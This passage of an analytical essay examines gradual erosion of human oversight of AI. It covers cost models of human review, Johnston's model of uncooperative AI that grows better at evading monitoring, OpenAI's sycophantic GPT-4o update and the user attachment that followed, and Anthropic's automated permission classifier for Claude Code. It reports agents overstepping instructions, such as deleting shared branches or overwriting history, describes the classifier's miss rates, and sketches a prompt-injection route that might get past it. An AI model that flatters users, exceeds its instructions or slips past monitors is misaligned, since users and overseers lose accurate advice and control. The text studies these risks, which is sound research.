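Premise 6 matters most to the claim that the loss is permanent. Bainbridge's work on operators' skills gives it some support, but airlines and regulators have shown that people can practise skills they seldom use.

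None of the four main authors quite claims that the outcome is inevitable. Hendrycks proposes regulation and institutions that reward cooperation, and Critch calls the problem tractable. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but that intervening is still possible. Some of their sentences are worded more strongly than their conclusions, which may be why readers remember the argument as a claim of inevitability.

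Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) comes closer to claiming inevitability. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions lose the capacity to govern without AI after 15 to 20 years. Combining formal ways to challenge AI decisions with guaranteed attention for neglected problems delays this to between 25 and 35 years but doesn't prevent it. The simulations show what follows from their assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real governments. Sahoo also recommends stronger measures, such as constitutionally protected budgets for preventing future problems, which would make little sense if no measure could work.

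### What a review is worth to a company

A simple model helps to show when premise 5 follows. Suppose a company's AI takes many similar actions, such as issuing refunds or changing customers' records, and a person can review each one first. The company saves money by keeping the review if

p × c × L > r

Here p is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, L is what a harmful action costs the company, and r is the cost of one review. The left side is the loss a review prevents on average.

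If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of these, and each harmful action costs the company $2,000, a review saves the company $0.10 on average. If the review costs $0.25, the company is $0.15 better off per action without it, so it drops the review even if nobody there is reckless or misunderstands the risk. But if each harmful action does $50,000 of damage in total, the same review would have saved society as a whole $2.50 on average, ten times what it cost.

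The company would keep the review if it expected to bear more than $5,000 of the damage, or a tenth of the total. Several kinds of rule could bring this about, but their details matter:

| Rule | What a review saves the company | Does it keep the review? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for harm to others | $0.10 | No |
| Full liability, and victims always win | $2.50 | Yes |
| Full liability, but victims win 1 case in 20 | $0.22 | No |
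| Full liability, with insurance at a fixed price | $0.10 | No |
| Full liability, with insurance that costs $2.40 less per reviewed action | $2.50 | Yes |
| No liability, but a $100 fine for each unreviewed action that inspectors find, and they find 1 in 500 | $0.30 | Yes |

Opacity weakens liability, since victims who can't find out what an AI did will win fewer cases. Critch's story includes this problem. Insurance at a fixed price protects the company from the consequences of dropping the review, but an insurer that charges less for reviewed actions gives the company nearly the same incentive as full liability. To offer that discount, the insurer has to be able to check that the reviews take place and work.

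Whether review pays for itself also depends on how attentive the reviewers are. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of planted commands rather than half. At that rate, the company would have to bear about $18,400 of the damage for review to break even.

The model also shows why the months without a correction that Hendrycks describes are poor evidence that a review is unnecessary. If a reviewer checks 5,000 actions, the chance of catching no harmful ones is about 78%, so most companies would see a perfect record even though each review was worth $2.50 to society. NASA drew a similar lesson from shuttle flights that returned safely.

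But review doesn't have to disappear in this model. Suppose the company can pick out the riskiest 1% of actions, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewing one of these risky actions saves the company $8 on average, so it keeps those reviews and drops the other 99%. It still catches 40% of harmful actions, compared with 50% when it reviewed everything. This result depends on knowing in advance which actions are risky, which is easier for refunds than for a new kind of task.

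Cheaper checking can have a similar effect. If a second AI program catches half of the harmful actions for $0.01 each, the company will use it even when the company's own share of the damage is only $2,000. Human oversight continues only if people keep revising the program, as with any automated check.

Dropping the review is sometimes the right decision. If improvements to the AI reduced harmful actions to one in 200,000, each review would cost $0.25 and save society less than $0.13. A person who counted approvals would still see a loss of oversight.

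A careful company is more vulnerable to competition when its profits are low. A company that earns $10 per action can afford to give up $0.15, while one that earns $0.20 can't do so for long if its rivals don't. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for cheap, standard services than for specialised ones, where customers may also pay for careful checking.

### Do companies have good reasons to keep control?

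The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet. They accept that it may transform society, but reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They argue that companies have business reasons to keep AI under control, because a badly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. They also want regulation to strengthen those reasons. In terms of the model, they think L is often larger than the drift argument assumes.

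Self-driving cars support them to some extent. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023, a car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Cruise lost far more than it would have paid to compensate one victim.

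In those cases, however, the harm was visible and the authorities could stop the cars. A lender whose AI wrongly rejects some applicants may never hear from them. Good business reasons aren't always enough even when the company bears the loss itself, as Knight Capital's failure to control its trading software shows.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on institutions. They expect advanced AI to transform society, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit how quickly this happens. They reject the view that superintelligence will simply remove these limits, which they call technological determinism. They argue that institutions provide stability in the meantime, but need serious reform.

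They also call for a broad set of defences and describe resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected. If good backups cut the damage from $50,000 to $5,000 in the example above, a review would save society exactly what it costs. Resilience can therefore make a loss of oversight less dangerous, but it doesn't restore oversight and may make people less willing to pay for it.

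Defenders of the drift argument reply most directly that companies' business reasons for oversight cover only the losses they bear themselves. They also argue that those reasons weaken as AI improves. If companies keep people in charge because AI makes too many mistakes, they will need fewer people as the mistakes decline. That may be harmless if the remaining mistakes are small, but it is a serious problem if they are rare and very large, or if the AI has learned to hide them. Christiano's worry about systems that only look well behaved is about hidden mistakes.

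Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will reliably correct the incentives. Companies already lobby against some AI regulation, and automation could give them more money for lobbying. The more profit a law requiring human oversight prevents, the greater the reward for evading it. Countries that adopt such laws may also lose economic power to countries that don't. For these reasons, they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

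This answer is strongest for competition between countries, because no regulator has authority over them. It is weaker within a country, where a regulator can overrule companies even when they have money and a reason to resist, as the SEC did with brokers. Slow adoption also helps, but only if legislators use the extra time. Nobody stopped Alaska Airlines from extending its maintenance interval, even though the change took years.

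The two sides disagree less about policy than about forecasts, including how likely AI is to escape human control. AI 2027 is a scenario in which this happens within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor wrote with authors from both camps, supports independent audits and more openness from developers, and opposes giving AI autonomous control of critical systems.

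### Can a good start keep AI under control?

Shulman's comment suggests that people who start with fairly well-behaved AI use it to improve matters, and that people who start without it lose control. David Johnston of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a mathematical model that can be used to test this idea. It covers AI systems that help to build later ones. Some of their work is "uncooperative", meaning it makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to lead to more uncooperative work.

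New uncooperative work comes from two sources. One is leakage, in which people or cooperative AI produce it by accident. The other is existing uncooperative AI, which passes on its behaviour. Developers detect and fix part of both:

new uncooperative work = (1 − share fixed) × (leakage + work passed on)

Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they observe, which is a share m / (m + e) of the total, where m stands for the monitoring methods they have built up and e for the ways misbehaviour can escape them. Cooperative AI and people add to m, while uncooperative AI adds to e. Ordinary growth also adds to e, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch.

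In the central case, 5% of AI work is uncooperative at the start, leakage is about 6%, and developers observe half of the problems and have fixed 28%. People do most of the development at first, but as AI takes over, uncooperative work that reproduces itself matters more. If developers continued to fix 28% of problems, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16%. But uncooperative AI also gets better at evading monitoring, so developers fix a smaller share of problems and the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. Johnston treats anything above 10% as high risk, but admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

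Changing the starting share makes no difference to this long-run result. A bath with the tap running and the drain open behaves in a similar way, since its water level settles at the same height however full it was to begin with. The rates do make a difference. Any one of these changes would keep the uncooperative share below 10%:

- about half as much leakage from AI
- about three times as much monitoring
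- fixing known problems about six times as fast

If Johnston's model is right, developers have to keep up the effort even after a careful start. Rasmussen reached a similar conclusion about safety campaigns. Starting conditions could still matter if there is a point of no return, as Sahoo assumes. Johnston's model isn't reliable there, because it leaves out how a large amount of uncooperative AI might resist correction.

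Johnston also ran the model many times with different plausible values. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. That figure depends on ranges that Johnston chose, some with little evidence, so it is not a forecast. When Johnston let leakage and the ability to reproduce vary over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell to between 20% and 29%, because a temporary setback can do lasting damage.

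Johnston's most important assumption is that all of today's measured misbehaviour is the kind that reproduces itself, though Johnston acknowledges that most of it isn't. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%. Johnston also starts by assuming that uncooperative AI spreads no better than cooperative AI, whereas Hendrycks expects it to spread better. Nobody has good measurements of how much misbehaviour reproduces itself or of which kind of AI spreads better.

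The runs suggest that developers would often get some warning. When Johnston looked at the point where AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, 60% of runs with no more observed misbehaviour than today ended well, compared with 29% of runs with more. But every good run had a bad one that looked almost the same, so a clean record couldn't rule out a bad outcome.

In the model, nobody acts on such a warning. Spending on monitoring stays in proportion to AI development however bad the results become, and no government intervenes. The model therefore describes what might happen if policy never changed. It does not address whether companies and governments would change policy in time, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues.

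## Users' attachment to chatbots, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it within days because users protested. This was a very small version of the situation Christiano described, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can hardly switch it off. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, but the restoration is one of the few cases in which users' dependence on an AI system visibly changed what its developer did.

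### How attachment could weaken oversight

Developers train chatbots partly on what users like. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two answers or come back the next day, and the developer adjusts the model to please them more often. People tend to like agreement and warmth, so the model becomes more agreeable, and some people come to depend on it for advice or company. If the developer later decides that the model agrees too much, fixing that means taking away something its customers value.

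Attachment to a chatbot could hide its faults, because users don't give low ratings to behaviour they enjoy. It could also make known faults expensive to correct, because angry customers cancel their subscriptions. Companies that tuned feeds for watch time faced a similar conflict, but few users were attached to an old ranking formula. Mitchell and colleagues add that satisfying answers may make users less sceptical, and so less likely to catch an AI system's mistakes.

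### The update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and then making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had limited sycophancy.

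A small increase in the weight given to user approval can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candid answer scores 0.70 on the main measure and 0.60 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.66 and 0.80. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.690 to 0.674, but if it counts for 20%, the flattering answer does, at 0.688 to 0.680.

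OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

This strongly suggests that user approval can hide a fault, because the approval outweighed the main warning OpenAI had. It is poor evidence that faults are hard to correct, since OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version the next day. But this fault may have been unusually easy to correct, because the flattery was obvious and few users could have become attached to a version that was three days old.

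OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also began testing for sycophancy before each launch, and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when users liked the new version.

### Removing GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Existing conversations switched to the nearest GPT-5 model. Willison called the removal a big surprise and said the loss of GPT-4o was the main complaint when OpenAI staff took questions online.

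Some users missed GPT-4o as a tool that suited their work, and others as something closer to a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular Reddit post whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Other users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

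OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025), he described people's attachment to particular models as "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and called the sudden removal a mistake. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised plenty of notice if OpenAI removed the model again, and planned to make GPT-5 warmer.

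OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than half as often as GPT-4o in its tests, though it had not presented GPT-4o's removal as a safety measure. Restoring GPT-4o because users were attached to it therefore kept a more sycophantic model in use for another six months.

OpenAI partly corrected the problem in the meantime. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for October 2025 explain that ChatGPT would send sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a newer model even if the user had chosen an older one without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o is such a model. Users could therefore keep the model they liked for ordinary conversation, while OpenAI replaced it where mistakes could do the most harm.

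On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how common the attachment was, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice.

Users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that a host mentioned thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman a few days before the retirement. This time OpenAI kept to its date, though it gave only 15 days' notice. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

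OpenAI also gave users some of what they had asked for. It credited their feedback with shaping GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's posts are not detailed enough to show whether the newer models became warmer without becoming more sycophantic. The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model people love, but it doesn't establish that oversight of ChatGPT improved.

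### What users rate highly

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 raised the question of how often people prefer answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

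In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. They were randomly assigned either a model that endorsed what they had done or one that disapproved. People with the agreeable model were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

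These figures show a preference, although the paper's title uses the word "dependence". The researchers asked people after a single conversation whether they would return, and didn't check whether they did or whether they found it hard to stop. The study also had no neutral model for comparison, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery.

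*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary chatbot use. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send its messages word for word.

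Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Most of these figures measure potential harm, because transcripts seldom show what the user did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message written by Claude and regretting it.

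Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But they gave well below average ratings when they appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, and in these cases they often expressed regret. A developer can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but not false beliefs that they still hold.

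Among conversations that users rated, potential harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause of this apparent drift. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would make the problem worse. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose the best answer to each prompt. Selecting answers this way did not substantially raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgement.

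### Emotional reliance over a month

Measuring whether attachment grows requires more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers set each version's manner by adjusting the model's internal numerical states, which makes it harder for users to change than if it were set by written instructions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

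| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 |

The warmer versions lost most of their early appeal, but participants still became more attached to them. These versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health or social lives. Moderately warm versions caused the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth.

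Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they came to like the AI less while becoming sadder to leave it. That share includes people who used the colder versions, and ordinary fluctuations in the ratings would put some people in this group by chance, so comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version rather than a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. This rose to one in every 11 when the warmer version also discussed personal matters and the colder one discussed politics.

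These results go beyond preference, since people still wanted to continue after losing some of their enjoyment. But they don't show that people had lost control. Someone can feel sad when a conversation ends and still be able to end it, and the study didn't test whether participants could stop if they wanted to.

The results also suggest that companies overestimate the commercial value of warmth. A warm model has a clear advantage in a short test, but the advantage is much smaller after a month, partly because people come to like the colder model more. A company that judged its models over months would have less reason to make them so friendly, although it would also notice if attached users were more likely to keep paying.

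Evidence about heavy use is harder to interpret. In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial's effects as small. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A survey described in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) linked attachment to both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self.

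An isolated person may find it hard to leave a chatbot because nothing else is available. Sharma and colleagues estimated that in about a quarter of conversations with marked reliance on Claude, the person's other sources of support were absent or had broken down. Making the chatbot less friendly wouldn't give these people anyone else to talk to.

### Memory and the cost of leaving

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which could increase attachment. To test this, Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model with access to their past chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on most measures of attachment. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens generally.

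Memory probably does more to make leaving difficult in practice. A person who has spent a year telling an assistant about their health, colleagues and writing style would have to explain it all again to a new one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September and October 2026 describe several features that could make leaving harder. Some subscribers can use "dots", agents that keep working between conversations and share one memory across the ChatGPT app and text messages. Users can also connect financial accounts and health records, or sign in to other companies' products with their ChatGPT account. Someone who leaves may have to set up each of these again elsewhere. The notes don't include figures on how many people use the features or how long replacing them would take.

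Tools for moving data make it somewhat easier to switch chatbots. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and EU law gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided, in a form that other services can read. Anthropic began letting Claude users import memories from other assistants in October 2025, and Google added a similar tool to Gemini in March 2026. The user asks the old assistant to list what it remembers and gives the list to the new one. Competition helps users because each company wants to make it easy to leave its rivals.

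These tools work best for facts, such as a food allergy or the names of a person's children. They can't transfer a model's manner, which is what many GPT-4o users missed. Those users still had their old conversations in August 2025, but GPT-5 answered them differently. Some people in the Claude study kept their own "memory files" to recreate an AI partner in each new conversation. The files could make a person less dependent on one company's memory feature without making that person less attached to the AI partner.

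### What companies and legislators have changed

OpenAI has tried to discourage emotional reliance as well as sycophancy. In October 2025, it added a section to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, against language that could isolate users or make them rely on the model emotionally. In March 2026, it reduced its chat model's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which invite users to keep talking. But in January it had made its chat model more conversational, and users can choose a friendlier style.

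A chatbot can be friendlier without giving worse advice. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether an answer sounded warm or machine-like, and this did not significantly affect how far it changed people's judgement. The effect depended on whether the answer endorsed what the person had done. A developer could therefore offer a warm model that disagrees when it should, though Kirk's results suggest that people would still become attached to it.

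Laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and immediate danger. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires similar safety procedures and break reminders for children, and lets people sue if a violation harms them. An early draft also restricted reward techniques that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

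These laws may prevent serious harm, but they do little about sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, yet the advice influenced their judgement just as much. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human may therefore have little effect on whether people follow its advice. Rules that China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025 address dependence more directly. They would forbid companies from designing services to be addictive or to replace human contact, and would require them to let users leave easily.

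In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from users' engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm. The companies' answers can give regulators information that user ratings leave out, but the orders don't require any company to change its product.

Lawsuits give companies a more direct reason to act. Since August 2025, several families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame partly on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has denied responsibility. The company didn't mention the lawsuits when it retired GPT-4o, so it isn't clear how much they influenced the decision.

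## From approving each action to automated checks, 2025 to 2026

People who use an AI agent have to decide how closely to check what it does, because it acts for them rather than only giving advice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default instead. Data the company has published about the change can help readers judge whether fewer approvals have meant less oversight.

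### How users change with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy covered whole Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on the company's API. Claude models classified the data because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

Users with about 750 sessions chose full automatic approval twice as often as new users, and the share of turns that users interrupted rose with experience from 5% to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts.

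The rise in automatic approval may be partly due to who the experienced users were. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted fewer approval requests from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some people probably changed the setting to suit their preferences rather than because they had learned to trust the agent.

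The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems, because a turn with automatic approval can contain many more actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new user interrupts 5% of turns with five actions each, and an experienced user interrupts 9% of turns with 20 actions each. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but less than half as often per action.

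The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest turns nearly doubled in length by January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, and Anthropic took this to suggest that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so a changing mix of users can easily change this measure.

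When Anthropic staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Interventions may have fallen because staff were watching less closely or because the agent needed less help.

In the sample of single actions, people were involved less often in more complex tasks. Human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, since Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

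Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions let people correct the agent when it is unsure, but they don't help when it is confident and wrong.

### How the automatic check works

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without their approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is very close to drift as defined earlier, since each rule saves a user a few clicks and nobody decides to stop checking.

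Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post from earlier in 2026, describes what happens when the agent proposes an action under the automatic check:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow them. It makes a quick first pass and flags anything that might be dangerous.
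3. If the first pass flags an action, the model reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read. Attackers can hide instructions in these files and pages, a technique called prompt injection, so a separate program scans them and warns the agent.

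The classifier is meant to prevent incidents like one at Anthropic, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. It would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in order to block fewer harmless ones. In tests on 10,000 actions from its own staff, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, adding the second pass raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%. This may still have been the safer choice, since users can turn the check off if it blocks too many harmless actions. With such a small sample, the true miss rate for the two passes together could plausibly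 be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to tidy a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

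On 14 August 2026 the check became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Large business customers could choose whether to use it, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most other Claude apps within a week, on the same three plans. It had published test results only for Claude Code. Mistakes in other apps may be harder to undo, because a user can't take back an email to a customer the way a programmer can usually restore a deleted line of code.

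Anthropic changed the default deliberately, so the change itself wasn't drift. But the reason for it came from drift, because the company could point out that users had largely stopped reviewing actions anyway.

### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

A research vendor hired by Anthropic ran the main test behind this decision. It gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous actually ran. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how far the two sets of decisions overlapped:

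| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that the testers, whose catch rate was 13.6%, caught very little that the classifier missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

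The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Someone whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully, and would know better which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, so the test provides little evidence of how either would handle subtler ones.

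Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Many of these rejections may have nothing to do with safety, since a user might simply prefer another approach. But the difference suggests that people pay more attention to requests that are less frequent and more substantial.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This supports the test's result, but less strongly than an experiment would, because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may have flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

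Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the check by attacking it with invented examples of misbehaviour, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the check also improved against attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against each of three Claude models running with the check, and none succeeded. But without the check, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, so this result is mostly evidence about the models. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic mode, and 5.83% of the same attacks on it succeeded.

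Willison wanted more independent confirmation of these results. He described an attack that might get through, in which a project's instructions for running its tests first download a harmless-looking program that then steals the user's data. He had predicted that coding agents would have their own Challenger disaster in 2026. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause serious harm, a protection that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command.

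### What a human review is still worth

The earlier review-cost model, which assumes one harmful action in 10,000 and $0.25 per review, shows how much these catch rates matter. If the company bears the full $50,000 loss from each harmful action, it loses an average of $5 per action without any check.

| Check | Share of harmful actions caught | Loss prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Person, average for the whole test | 13.6% | $0.68 |
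| Person, after 50 or more requests | 5% | $0.25 |
| Classifier | 89% | $4.45 |
| Person added to the classifier | 0.6% more | $0.03 |

A person's review is worth its $0.25 cost on average, but by the time the person has seen 50 requests, it only breaks even. (The cost may be lower for tired reviewers, since clicking carelessly takes less time than reading carefully.) Once the company has the classifier, having a person review every action is no longer worth the cost. The classifier leaves about $0.55 of expected loss per action, so a person would have to catch 45% of what it misses to justify the review, and the testers caught 5%.

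Human review is worth more for riskier actions. If one action in 100 could do the same damage, as might be true of changes to a live payment system, reviewers who did as poorly as the testers would still save about $2.85 per review on top of what the classifier saves. A reviewer who saw only a few such requests a day would probably do better than the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

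The model leaves out the commercial gain from fewer interruptions, which adds to the pressure toward less oversight. Anthropic says that adopters of the automatic check on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes, and it promotes the check as a way to let Claude work alone for hours. Those adopters may already have been more productive, but a manager who believes the figure has a strong reason to turn the check on.

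### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

The decline within a session could be ordinary tiredness, which a break would cure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", applying Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise AI agents.

A programmer who wants to finish a feature today must also judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe, while the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People take shortcuts to keep up. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. The high rejection rate for plans is therefore only partly reassuring, because someone who reads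 the plan carefully may not notice when the agent departs from it.

They argue that, over months, people who hand over their work also lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Beginners may never acquire that knowledge, and experts can rely too much on an agent in areas slightly outside their expertise, such as an unfamiliar programming language. There is plenty of opportunity for this, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study.

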